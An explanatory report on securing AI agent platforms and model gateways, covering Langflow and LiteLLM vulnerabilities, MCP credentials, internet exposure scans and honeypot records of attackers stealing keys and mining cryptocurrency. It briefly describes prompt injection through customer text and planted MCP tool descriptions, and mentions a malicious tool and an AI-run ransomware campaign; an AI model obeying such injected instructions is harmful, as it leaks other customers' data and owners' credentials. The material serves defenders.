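# Securing AI agents and AI development tools as production systems

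## What an AI agent deployment consists of, and when an experiment counts as production

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out. An agent handling a complaint may search a database, open a photo and send an email, in an order that no programmer fixed beforehand. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of traditional software and AI models. Both parts create security problems. The traditional software has the weaknesses of any server. As six government agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". The model adds another security problem because it chooses actions partly on the basis of text that strangers wrote.

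Companies often connect a prototype agent to a paid model, company data and a cloud account before anyone has reviewed its security. How risky this is depends on what the prototype is connected to.

### The parts of a support agent

Take an online shop that is trying out an agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. The shop is invented, but the products named below are real, and so is the way they handle keys and passwords. The prototype has these parts:

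- The model, a large language model that a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers and bills by use.
- An agent-building platform, here Langflow: a server on which people assemble agents from ready-made blocks and then run them.
- A model gateway, here LiteLLM: a server that passes requests to several model providers and holds their keys.
- Tools, the functions through which the agent acts, such as looking up an order or sending an email.
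- A database of customers and orders.
- Cloud storage for customers' photos and invoices.
- A code repository on GitHub, with the agent's instructions and the shop's own code.
- Logs, a running record of what came in, what the model answered and which tools ran.

Kim and colleagues divide tools into retrieval tools, which only collect information, and execution tools, which change something by writing files, sending emails or running commands. Most prototypes start with retrieval tools, and developers add execution tools when somebody wants the demo to do more.

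### One request, and the credentials it uses

Almost every connection between these parts needs a credential, meaning a key, token, password or certificate that lets its holder use a service. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photo, the shop's website forwards the message to Langflow with an API key, which is a long secret string. Anyone who has the string can make the same requests. The website reads the key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers commonly keep such values in a plain text file called .env, next to the code.

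Langflow now needs a key for the gateway. It encrypts such keys and stores them in an internal database, according to its documentation page *Global variables*. At start-up it also copies keys from the environment into that database for every existing user, unless an administrator turns this off, so one key can exist in two places. Encryption helps against a thief who gets only the database, but much less against someone who controls the server, since the decryption key may be there too. The sample service file in Langflow's *Environment variables* sets both the encryption key and the administrator's password as environment variables. All users share that one encryption key, and the database vendor EnterpriseDB warns in its own Langflow documentation that a compromise of the database or the key exposes every user's stored values. Deleting a model provider's key from Langflow does not cancel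 it, according to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, so the shop has to cancel it at the provider.

Langflow sends the gateway the customer's message and a virtual key that works only at the gateway. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the next steps. The gateway looks for the key in its cache, then in its database if the cache doesn't have it. It checks that the key is still within its budget and applies rate limits before calling the provider with the provider's own key. It records the spending after sending the reply.

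Some of these keys are much more useful to a thief than others. A thief with the virtual key can spend up to its budget, while one with a provider key can use the shop's account with that provider directly, without the gateway's limits. LiteLLM's *Production rollout* describes a "salt key" that the gateway uses to encrypt the credentials it stores. The administrator's master key can create other keys. The shop sets it in a configuration file or an environment variable, as LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains, and the login for the gateway's database is also in an environment variable.

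The model first responds with a request to look up the order. It has no connection to the database, so the platform runs the lookup and sends back the result. The model and platform may go back and forth several times before the customer gets an answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes this loop step by step. The tool logs in to the database for the lookup with a user name and password from its own environment. It fetches the photo using a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person.

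A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits and the resources it permits them on. For example, Langflow's instructions for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, include a service account whose scope is limited to one section of the cluster but broad within it. The account can read, create, change and delete the secrets stored there.

Finally, the platform and the gateway write logs, which can contain the customer's name and address, whatever the database returned and, occasionally, a key that a tool printed in an error message.

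### How the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, offers a common format for connecting to tools, so developers don't have to write separate code for each one. Its documentation distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that coordinates the model and its connections; in the shop, that is Langflow. The host opens a client for each connection, and each client talks to exactly one server. The server offers tools that the agent can call and data that it can read, and it can run on the same machine or a remote one. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's development kits at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems also download software, so the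 figure is a better measure of activity than of the number of users.

Authorization, the check on what a caller may do, is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. Remote servers that support it should use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. Under OAuth, an authorization server issues a credential called a token, typically after a person approves the access. An MCP server must reject tokens meant for a different service, and a client should request only the scopes, or permissions, it needs. A local server instead takes its credentials from the environment in which it starts. Smithery, a company in the MCP business, shows the usual arrangement on its blog, where a configuration file on the developer's machine starts a local GitHub server and passes it a personal access token. If the shop's developer works this way, the deployment includes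 the developer's laptop and everything on GitHub that the token gives access to.

Least privilege means giving each identity only the access its task needs, which is easy to neglect in practice. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of the GitHub MCP server gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which allowed a malicious tool to copy material from private repositories into public ones.

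### How outsiders get in

The attack surface is every point where an outsider can send input to a system or influence it. For the shop's agent, it includes the chat window, the attached photo and any web page the agent reads. It also includes Langflow's login page and the gateway if they can be reached from the internet. Third-party MCP servers are part of it too, because the model reads their tool descriptions, where an attacker can plant instructions.

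Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. For example, a customer might write a complaint that includes an instruction to add other customers' addresses to the reply. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's text as one stream of words, and no method yet reliably makes it treat the customer's text only as information. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still said that input filtering gives only partial protection.

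Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run their own code on someone else's server, usually through a flaw in the server's software. It doesn't depend on what the model does. On the Langflow server, such code could read the environment variables, the database and quite possibly the key that decrypts the database.

Publicly disclosed flaws usually receive a CVE number, an identifier made up of a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2025-49596 is a remote code execution flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool developers use to test MCP servers; NSA lists it as fixed in version 0.14.1. A severity score, usually on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10, rates a flaw by whether an attacker can use it over a network, whether they need to log in first, and how much control they gain. The KEV catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains, lists vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.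 Attackers may be exploiting a flaw scored 7 today and never use one scored 9.8. The published score also doesn't account for the credentials a particular server holds, which often determine how much damage an attacker can do in an agent deployment.

### Four tests for production

Engineers usually say that a system is in production once customers or colleagues depend on it. For security purposes that definition misses too much. It is more useful to ask what an outsider could do with the system:

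1. Does it hold working credentials?
2. Can it reach real data?
3. Can it change anything outside itself, for example by sending an email, writing to a database or starting a cloud server?
4. Can untrusted people or untrusted content reach it?

A system counts as production if untrusted people or content can reach it and it holds a working credential, reads real data, or can change something outside itself.

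This is a working definition, not an official standard. The most similar published rule is Meta's, under which an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a single session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta's rule is more permissive because it is for deciding whether an agent may act without a human checking it, while the four tests are for deciding whether anyone needs to review the system at all.

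Whether an experiment counts as production also depends on its credentials. Meta describes an agent in a test environment, without sensitive data or systems, and concludes that a successful prompt injection there would have no meaningful impact. That holds only if the test environment contains no key that works elsewhere. A thief who copies a model key from a demo can run up charges from another machine, even if every customer in the demo is made up. Such a key could count among Meta's "sensitive systems", but people tend to forget that the keys in test environments are real.

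Three versions of the shop's prototype come out as follows.

| | Laptop demo with fake data | Internal pilot with a live database | Forgotten test server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working credentials | Yes, a model key | Yes | Yes, until someone revokes them |
| Real data | No | Yes | Perhaps an old copy |
| Can change things outside itself | No | Depends on its tools and database login | Depends on what its old keys allow |
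| Untrusted people or content | No | Yes, through customers' text | Yes, from the internet |
| Production? | No | Yes | Yes |

A laptop demo stays out of production only while the developer is its sole user, it accepts no outside connections, and it reads only the developer's own data. These conditions can change without anyone deciding to change them. A flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for servers still under development, let attackers run code through crafted messages.

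The pilot is the case people are most likely to dispute, because only employees can log in. But a live customer database is full of text that customers typed, such as delivery notes, complaints and even names, so an agent that reads real data tends to read untrusted content too. A read-only database login would limit what an injected instruction could change, but it wouldn't stop the agent from including one customer's details in an answer to another.

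Of the three, an attacker would probably choose the forgotten server, even though its orders may all be fictional. Somebody set it up for a trial, gave it an internet address and moved on to other work. Its keys still work, and nobody installs updates or reads the logs.

### Why the label "experimental" offers no protection

An attacker who finds that server sees an address, a login page and perhaps a version number. Labeling the server "experimental" in a project plan makes no difference to the attacker. LiteLLM's gateway checks whether a virtual key is valid, within budget and within its rate limits, so a key from an abandoned trial passes as easily as one from a finished product.

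Teams nevertheless tend to skip security review for pilots. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that individuals and small teams with limited security expertise frequently deploy model servers and agent-building platforms, and frequently expose them directly to untrusted networks. The introduction offers this as an observation, without a count, and the paper comes from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent that is presenting its own scanning tool. But the observation fits the way people build these systems. One of MCP's stated design principles is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", and a developer who can connect a tool in an afternoon has little reason to wait weeks for a security team.

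Timing is probably the larger problem. Companies tend to review security at launch, but a pilot may never have a launch and may instead gain users, data sources and tools one at a time. NSA gives the example of a trivial MCP server for weather information that a developer deploys without restrictions and someone later repurposes to handle sensitive data about the people or assets at a location. NSA adds that an MCP server can often gain new capabilities or data after users have approved it, without asking them to approve it again. Automated checks may also miss the change. Yang and colleagues found that mainstream scanning databases largely lack entries for AI components, so a company's routine scan can fail to identify a Langflow server.

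## How exposed agent-building servers are found and taken over

A company's own scan may miss a Langflow server, but outsiders can find one easily. Langflow listens on port 7860 by default, according to the security company TrendAI, so an attacker can send a short request to that port on millions of addresses and note which ones answer. Attackers can also find servers by name. Websites that encrypt their traffic need certificates, and the organizations that issue them record them in public lists called Certificate Transparency logs. Anyone can search those lists for names that begin with "ai." or "llm.", and the online shop's forgotten test server might well have such a name.

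### How many AI servers are open to the internet

In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr searched the certificate logs in 2026 for generic AI names and the names of popular AI programs. Marr works for Intruder, which sells this kind of scanning. The search found just over 2 million hosts, with about 1 million services reachable from the internet. Marr then counted how many could be accessed without a login.

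| Program | What it does | Servers found | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs AI models on the owner's hardware | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Flowise | Agent-building platform | More than 2,650 | 92 | About 3% |
| Langflow | Agent-building platform | More than 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page for AI models | More than 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

For Ollama, Marr sent the word "Hello" to every server that listed a model and counted the replies. The 31% is therefore a share of the Ollama servers that had a telltale name and could be reached from outside, not of all Ollama installations, many of which run on laptops that outsiders can't reach. Marr concludes that the problem is growing because a Cisco study of September 2025 found 18%. That conclusion would follow only if both companies had chosen their servers in a similar way, which is doubtful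 because choosing by name is unusual.

Some open servers exposed more than free models. Marr found 518 models that were front ends for well-known commercial ones, so strangers could use the commercial models at the server owner's expense. One open Flowise server showed visitors the complete workings of a chatbot business and a list of its stored credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but a visitor might still have been able to reach the data behind them by running the bots that used them.

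Marr's low figure for Langflow, 25 servers, counts only those that required no login. Several of Langflow's worst flaws can be exploited without logging in, so the safety of the other servers depends mostly on which version they run. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity report hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers online, with the largest concentration in the United States, but they don't give an exact number. They work for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities.

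How often outsiders look for these servers is harder to determine. Researchers usually study this with honeypots, which are systems deliberately exposed to observe attackers. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026, but 80,469 of them (88%) came from two addresses over eleven days, starting on December 28. The two machines sent harmless messages, most often "hi", to more than 73 model endpoints, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

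The purpose was probably to find servers that pass requests on to paid models. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker building a list of targets, because the same two addresses had tried to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities. It thinks a smaller campaign in the same data, which tried to make servers contact an outside address, probably came from security researchers or bug bounty hunters. GreyNoise's total is therefore good evidence that somebody was mapping open AI servers at scale, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many attackers there are or how many servers they broke into.

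### Why a platform that runs users' code is hard to secure

Langflow runs its users' code as part of its normal work, whereas most web servers should never run a stranger's code. Users connect building blocks, called components, into a flow. Each component is a piece of Python that users can edit, and the server runs the code in every component when it builds the flow.

The person who discovered a 2026 flaw in Langflow wrote on HackerNoon that, in the version tested, the code in a user's component ran with the same rights as the server and was not isolated from the rest of the program. Langflow's safety therefore depended on controlling who could submit code at every endpoint, meaning every address on the server that accepts a particular kind of request.

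An endpoint that seems harmless can still be dangerous. Langflow, for example, has an endpoint that checks whether a component's code is valid, and the check runs some of that code. An attacker who can send requests to this endpoint can therefore run code without building a flow or starting an agent.

Automatic login makes an exposed Langflow server easier to take over, because it gives an administrator's session to anyone who requests one, without a password. The setting suits a developer trying Langflow on a laptop, where nobody else can reach the server. It was on by default in March 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), an open vulnerability database's copy of GitHub's advisory on one of the Langflow flaws.

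In two of the three break-ins on TrendAI's Langflow honeypots, the attacker requested an automatic, anonymous login seconds before sending the attack. In January 2026, a neighboring honeypot received the same series of requests but refused the login and was not compromised. TrendAI doesn't call the automatic login setting decisive, because its recordings don't show whether the attack would have worked without the session. Still, the setting was the clearest difference between the compromised honeypots and the one that wasn't, and turning it off takes an administrator very little effort.

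### How the same flaw returned at other endpoints

The first Langflow flaw that attackers are known to have exploited, CVE-2025-3248, was in the endpoint that checks code. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes how versions before 1.3.0 accepted requests to this endpoint from anyone. Langflow fixed the flaw by requiring a login. CISA added it to its KEV catalog on May 5, 2025, four weeks after the flaw was published.

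The fix limited who could use that one endpoint, but the endpoint still ran submitted code without restrictions, and so did others. The researcher writing on HackerNoon found the next flaw, CVE-2026-33017, by looking at what Langflow had already fixed and searching for the same pattern elsewhere.

The search found two endpoints that build flows. One serves logged-in developers, and the other serves visitors to public flows, such as customers who open a chatbot through a link. The public endpoint has no login because customers don't have Langflow accounts. Both endpoints also accepted an optional, complete flow definition from the caller, which the server used in place of the one in its database. This lets developers test changes before saving them, but on the public endpoint it also let anonymous visitors send a flow containing hostile code, which the server ran.

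An attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which people can find through shared chatbot links. If automatic login was on, the attacker could create a public flow instead. Requiring a login, as Langflow had done in 2025, would have broken every public chatbot. The researcher proposed making the public endpoint use only flows already in the database.

OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) describes another way to run code without a login through a public flow, in versions before 1.9.2. Langflow also tried to block public flows from using components that can execute code, but according to Rapid7, its blocklist missed several kinds of agent component, which left versions up to 1.10.1 open to the same sort of attack at the same endpoint. A blocklist has to include every component that can execute code from the start, and someone has to update it whenever Langflow adds another.

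On August 24, 2026, IBM, which owns Langflow, disclosed a flaw in a public endpoint added with a new feature that lets agents call one another. According to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), the restriction meant to block code execution there didn't work properly, so an attacker could run code if the feature was on and a flow was open without a login.

On October 28, IBM published four more flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, reports that two of them scored 9.8 and could be exploited without an account, and that one of those two let attackers run any code. A third let someone with a low-level account get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit a component containing operating system commands. The flaws affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM offered no workaround. As of early November, only version 1.13.0 was safe from them.

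### How quickly attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017

CVE-2026-33017 is the best-documented case of a rapid attack. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attack on the security company's honeypots about 20 hours after the advisory. But published accounts disagree about when the advisory appeared and which version fixed the flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 25 | The researcher reports the flaw to Langflow through GitHub |
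| March 10 | Langflow acknowledges the report and adds a fix to its public code |
| March 16 | Langflow publishes its advisory |
| March 17, 20:05 UTC | GitHub finishes reviewing the advisory for its general database |
| March 18, 16:04 UTC | Sysdig records the first attack on a honeypot |
| March 18, 20:55 UTC | An intruder gets as far as copying environment variables |
| March 25 | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog |
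| April 14 | Langflow releases version 1.9.0 |

Sysdig counts from 20:05 on March 17, the minute GitHub reviewed the advisory, according to the timestamp OSV reproduces. The researcher gives March 16 as the publication date and was in a position to know, having had to persuade Langflow to publish the advisory after the team first closed it without publishing it. Most likely, both dates are correct because the advisory appeared on Langflow's own GitHub page on March 16 and in GitHub's general database the next day.

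Counting from the earlier date, attackers took between 40 and 64 hours, depending on the time of day and the time zone. The 20-hour figure is still useful because many companies learn of flaws through automatic alerts based on the general database. Attackers could have had a longer head start than either figure shows, because the fix had been visible in Langflow's public code since March 10. Anyone who read the changes closely could have worked out the flaw more than a week before Sysdig saw an attack. Sysdig set up its honeypots only after the advisory, so it couldn't have seen any earlier attacks.

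The disagreement over versions did more practical harm. GitHub's entry of March 17 listed 1.8.1 as the last affected version, which implied that the next release would be safe. Langflow then released 1.8.2, and its release notes mentioned a fix for the flaw. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, couldn't find the fix in 1.8.2's code, so they tried the public exploit on it. The exploit worked on both the Python package and the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of Langflow with everything it needs to run. Langflow confirmed that 1.9.0 was the first fixed version, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) now lists it as such.

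Version 1.9.0 came out on April 14, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), so companies had no safe regular release to install for 27 days after the first recorded attack. An attacker could still take over the server of a company that had followed the release notes and updated to 1.8.2 at once. Sysdig's advice to block outside access to the endpoint or switch off public flows did help. Engelberg and Ouzan, of the software security company JFrog, also found that the exploit failed against a nightly build, an automatically produced test version of Langflow.

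Sysdig presents the Langflow case as part of a trend toward faster attacks. It cites Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how long attackers take to exploit a flaw, for a median that fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Sysdig puts the median time for companies to install a patch at about 20 days. Sysdig sells software that detects intrusions in progress, so it has a commercial interest in showing that attacks are getting faster. The Langflow attackers did act within days of an advisory, but they had little to work out because the advisory, as OSV reproduces it, included a complete working exploit.

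Attackers took much longer to exploit other Langflow flaws. Reiter and colleagues list twelve that attackers had exploited by mid-August 2026. VulnCheck added eleven of these to its list that year, including one in August that has a CVE number from 2024. Attackers may therefore still exploit an old flaw that nobody has attacked yet.

The same list shows gaps and delays in the KEV catalog. CISA had included only six of the twelve flaws. It added CVE-2026-33017 six days after VulnCheck did, and CVE-2026-0770, another flaw in the code-checking endpoint, five months after. VulnCheck sells a competing list, so it has an interest in the comparison. Even so, a company that updates Langflow only when a flaw appears in the KEV catalog will sometimes be months late.

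### What intruders did on the honeypots

Sysdig ran vulnerable Langflow servers across several cloud providers and regions. In the 48 hours after the advisory, it recorded attacks from six addresses. Four of them sent the same command within about half an hour to test whether the flaw could be exploited. Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind all four.

The other two addresses went further. One listed the server's files and tried to download another program from a machine that was already set up. The other copied the environment variables, searched for database files and .env files, and read what it found. The online shop's deployment keeps its keys in those places. Both addresses sent their findings to the same server, so they too may have belonged to one operator, and the six addresses could represent as few as two attackers. Less than five hours passed between the first test command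 and the copying of environment variables.

VulnCheck watched for longer. Reiter and colleagues set up real, vulnerable copies of Langflow and followed two intruders for weeks.

One intruder wanted credentials. VulnCheck put the honeypot online on May 12, 2026, with automatic login on, and the intruder got in eight days later through a flaw in how Langflow handled uploaded files. The intruder installed a program for collecting credentials, tools for routing traffic through the server, and remote-control software normally used by IT support staff. An hourly task that would restart the intruder's software appeared on May 29. The credential collector ran the next day, and it gathered the keys and sent them out in about 20 seconds. By June 8 the server had an open connection to a chat channel through which the intruder could send it commands.

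The other intruder, who wanted computing power, got in on April 22 through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw Langflow had fixed a year earlier, and left a marker file on the server. Almost four weeks later, the intruder returned to install tools for routing traffic, and on May 29 started mining the cryptocurrency Monero. On June 10, the intruder switched off the server's audit log, which records what programs do. In late June, the intruder used a second Langflow flaw to install more software, scanned for other targets, and connected from the honeypot to another machine.

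The two cases call for different defenses. The owner could notice a miner within hours from high processor use, and will eventually notice it from the electricity or cloud bill. A 20-second theft of credentials leaves hardly any trace on the server, and the owner may first learn of it from a model provider's invoice. But the credential thief was on the server for ten days before running the collector, and anyone who noticed the unfamiliar remote-control software in that time could have canceled the keys before the thief took them.

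TrendAI's study is the longest. Its Langflow honeypots ran from May 13, 2025 to July 31, 2026 and recorded 1,180 requests to the code-checking endpoint from 70 addresses, an average of fewer than three a day. About half the requests came from three addresses, which TrendAI links to a single operation. More than half of all requests, 636, did not fit any of the eight purposes TrendAI defined. The rest included 33 that tried to read the server's list of user accounts and 33 that only checked whether code would run.

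Attackers took over TrendAI's honeypots (decoy servers) three times, in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. All three break-ins led to the same mining operation, which TrendAI named LF3. During the January break-in, the operator stopped five programs belonging to two rival groups, so at least three parties had been using one honeypot. The operator also tried and failed to gain full administrator rights, but the miner ran without them. A script that needed no special rights fetched the operator's software again every three minutes. Restricting the account that Langflow runs under is worthwhile, but it won't stop an intruder from mining, and that account can usually read Langflow's own keys.

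TrendAI lists other operations that have attacked Langflow, including a botnet that floods websites with traffic and a ransomware campaign run by an AI agent. Attackers can also make money from a compromised server by reselling stolen access to AI models.

### CVE-2026-0768 and the trouble with counting by flaw

CVE-2026-0768 is another flaw in Langflow's code-checking endpoint. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and gives an attacker full administrator rights on the server. The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's program for reporting vulnerabilities, told Langflow about the flaw in July 2025 and published it on January 9, 2026. The official CVE record followed on January 23 (GCVE, 2026) and still listed no exploitation in late February.

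Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports that VulnCheck saw attacks starting August 29. VulnCheck's honeypots in the UK recorded more than 50 attempts within hours on August 30 and over 360 by September 1, from about 20 addresses in six countries, mostly Russia. The attackers looked for Langflow's signing key and administrator password, Amazon cloud credentials, OpenAI keys, and the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to other servers.

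The gap of almost eight months between disclosure and attack in the public record may be partly due to how attacks are labeled. According to TrendAI, three flaws (CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-0770) all affect the code-checking endpoint, and attacks on them look identical from outside. Which CVE number applies depends on the version of Langflow and on whether the caller had a session. TrendAI had been recording such requests since May 2025, so people may have been sending the same request to the same kind of server long before August 29, when VulnCheck first counted an attack under this CVE number.

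Automatic login may also explain why the official descriptions seem to conflict. Langflow added a login check to this endpoint in version 1.3.0, yet the Zero Day Initiative says that attackers need no login in versions up to 1.4.2. Both can be true if the server gives a session to anyone who requests one.

It is unclear whether Langflow has fixed CVE-2026-0768. According to Holm Security, as of September 1 Langflow had published no advisory naming the flaw, and neither the Zero Day Initiative nor the US government's vulnerability database listed a fixed version. That day Langflow released versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0 with stricter checks on component code, and 1.12.0 also added an optional sandbox, which confines code while it runs. Holm Security, which sells vulnerability scanners, calls the upgrade "necessary but unverified". The four flaws that IBM announced in October don't include CVE-2026-0768.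 The 1.4.2 limit on affected versions doesn't establish that later versions are safe, because it may only reflect which version the finder tested.

The related CVE-2026-0770 affects versions up to 1.7.3. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* found no patch for it as of July 27, more than five months after VulnCheck listed it as exploited. Administrators can't tell from version numbers whether these flaws are fixed. It is sensible to run the newest release and also keep the server off the public internet, so that its safety doesn't depend on a particular fix working.

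### What honeypots can't count

Honeypots are good evidence of which flaws attackers use, how soon they start and which files they open first. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to one, so almost everything that happens there is either an attack or a test by researchers.

Honeypot data can't show how many companies have lost keys. Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three Langflow flaws, but all of them took place on VulnCheck's own honeypots, and one automated script can succeed against the same server hundreds of times. Honeypot owners also leave flaws open on purpose and let intruders stay for weeks, while a real administrator might have updated the server or noticed a cryptocurrency miner. The number of IP addresses doesn't show how many attackers there were either, since one attacker can use many addresses.

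Security firms can report different dates for the first attack on the same flaw. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-33497, which lets outsiders read Langflow's files, as exploited on August 11, 2026. CrowdSec first saw an attempt to exploit it on August 19.

VulnCheck counted hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers, which gives a rough idea of how many an attacker could break into over the internet at one time, though some are probably honeypots. Nobody has published a count of the servers attackers actually entered. The number of servers is also a poor guide to the damage, because a single test server can hold the key to a large company's cloud account.

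### Why updating does not undo a theft

An update fixes the faulty program on the server, but any key an intruder has already copied keeps working until someone revokes it. Holm Security advises anyone who has run an exposed, vulnerable server to assume that intruders got in, and to replace the Langflow administrator key and all cloud, AI and SSH keys on the server.

Updating a Langflow server may not lock out an attacker who has exploited CVE-2026-33497. Langflow signs its login tokens with a secret key and accepts any token with a valid signature. In versions before 1.7.1, the vulnerability let an outsider read the file containing that key with a single request. CrowdSec saw attempts from 275 IP addresses between August 19 and August 31, 2026. Installing a new version doesn't change the key, so an attacker who has stolen it can still make valid login tokens for the updated server. CrowdSec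 advises upgrading and then replacing the key. The order matters because a new key on an old version can be stolen in the same way.

An update also leaves the intruder's own software running. On VulnCheck's honeypots, that software included the hourly task and, in the miner's case, a spare copy in a storage volume, which normally survives when an administrator replaces the Langflow container. It is safer to cancel the old keys immediately, build a new server without copying programs or scheduled tasks from the old one, and only then issue new keys. The logs may not show whether these steps are necessary. On the miner's honeypot, the audit log had been off for two weeks when the intruder connected to the next machine.

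## Why attackers target model gateways and stolen AI access

A credential thief on VulnCheck's honeypot took about 20 seconds to collect the keys from one Langflow server. A model gateway could yield far more in the same time, because it holds the provider keys for every application that sends requests through it. Anyone who has one of these keys can run expensive models on the owner's account.

### What each of the gateway's secrets protects

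Companies use LiteLLM to manage keys and costs in one place and to change providers without rewriting their code, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. At the online shop, the support agent would have one virtual key and the developers' coding assistant another. The gateway checks the virtual key on each request, then calls the provider with the real key. Nobody can steal the real key from the agent because the agent never receives it.

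Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists several secrets held by the gateway itself among the things an intruder could reach. They serve different purposes, and a thief could do different things with each.

| Secret | Purpose | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual key | Identifies one application or user to the gateway | Run the permitted models, up to the key's budget |
| Master key | Gives the administrator control of the gateway | Create keys, change settings and start programs on the server |
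| Encryption key (LiteLLM's "salt key") | Protects the provider keys in the database | Decrypt those keys, given a copy of the database |
| Database login | Lets the gateway read and write its records | Read and change records of users, keys and settings |
| Provider key | Gives access to the company's account with a model provider | Run models without the gateway's limits |

As on a Langflow server, encryption does little to protect provider keys from an attacker who can run code on the gateway. Any keys in the configuration file or environment variables are stored in plain text.

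Suppose the shop had no gateway and copied one OpenAI key into every application. If the key leaked, the shop would have to replace it everywhere, and the invoice wouldn't show which application had spent the money. With a gateway, the administrator can cancel one application's virtual key without interrupting the others. Each application also has its own budget, and the logs show who used what.

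This convenience also means that one break-in can expose every provider key at once, along with the prompts and answers that pass through. Central logging can also leak secrets without a break-in. *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describes a bug from March 2026 that could copy callers' keys into the spending logs in plain text. The bug affected gateways with a certain kind of custom check on requests. Administrators could see the keys in the logs. If the gateway sent its records to the company's monitoring system, anyone with access to that system could see them too.

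Using a gateway makes sense if the company protects it better than it protected the separate applications, but companies often don't. Clark (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-42208* that application teams frequently set up gateways outside the usual security review, and that these gateways may hold production keys without any monitoring. LiteLLM also doesn't tie a key to a particular network address by default, so a stolen key works from any machine that can reach the gateway.

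### Three ways into LiteLLM in spring 2026

In April and May 2026, LiteLLM's users learned of several serious flaws. What an attacker needed to begin with varied a good deal.

| Flaw | Starting access | Result | Complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | A network connection to the gateway | Reading the database and possibly changing it | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid gateway key | Running commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
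| Obsidian Security's chain of three flaws | An ordinary user account | Administrator rights and remote code execution | 1.83.14 |

CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in how the gateway checked virtual keys. Affected versions inserted the caller's text directly into the database query that looked up the key, so a caller could send text that the database would partly treat as instructions. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that attackers needed no login. Version 1.83.7 passes the key to the database separately from the query, so the database no longer treats any of it as instructions.

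Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, reports that the first attempt to exploit the flaw came 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's general database on April 24. As with Langflow, the advisory was on the project's own page earlier, in this case from April 20, so attackers had had more than five days. The attacker ignored the tables of users and teams and went directly for the virtual keys, the provider keys and the gateway's settings. When a query failed, the attacker corrected the capitalization of a table name, which suggests some knowledge of LiteLLM's code.

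Clark saw nobody use a stolen key afterward and doesn't call the incident a confirmed compromise, so the often-repeated 36 hours is the time to a first attempt. Stronger evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw came on May 8, when CISA added it to the KEV catalog with a three-day deadline for federal agencies.

Clark lists the stored provider keys among the secrets an attacker could reach. Obsidian Security points out that LiteLLM encrypts these keys in its database, so an attacker would also have needed the salt key to read them. Relying on that encryption after an attack would still be unwise. Clark advises replacing every virtual key, master key and provider key on any vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet.

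An attacker with any valid LiteLLM key could exploit CVE-2026-42271. LiteLLM can connect agents to MCP servers, and a local MCP server is a program that the gateway starts with a command. Two endpoints let users test such a server before saving it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, the gateway ran whatever command the request contained and checked only that the caller had a valid key. The shop gave the support agent's virtual key a small budget to limit the harm from a leak, but a thief could have used that key to take control of the gateway. Version 1.83.7 restricts the test to administrators.

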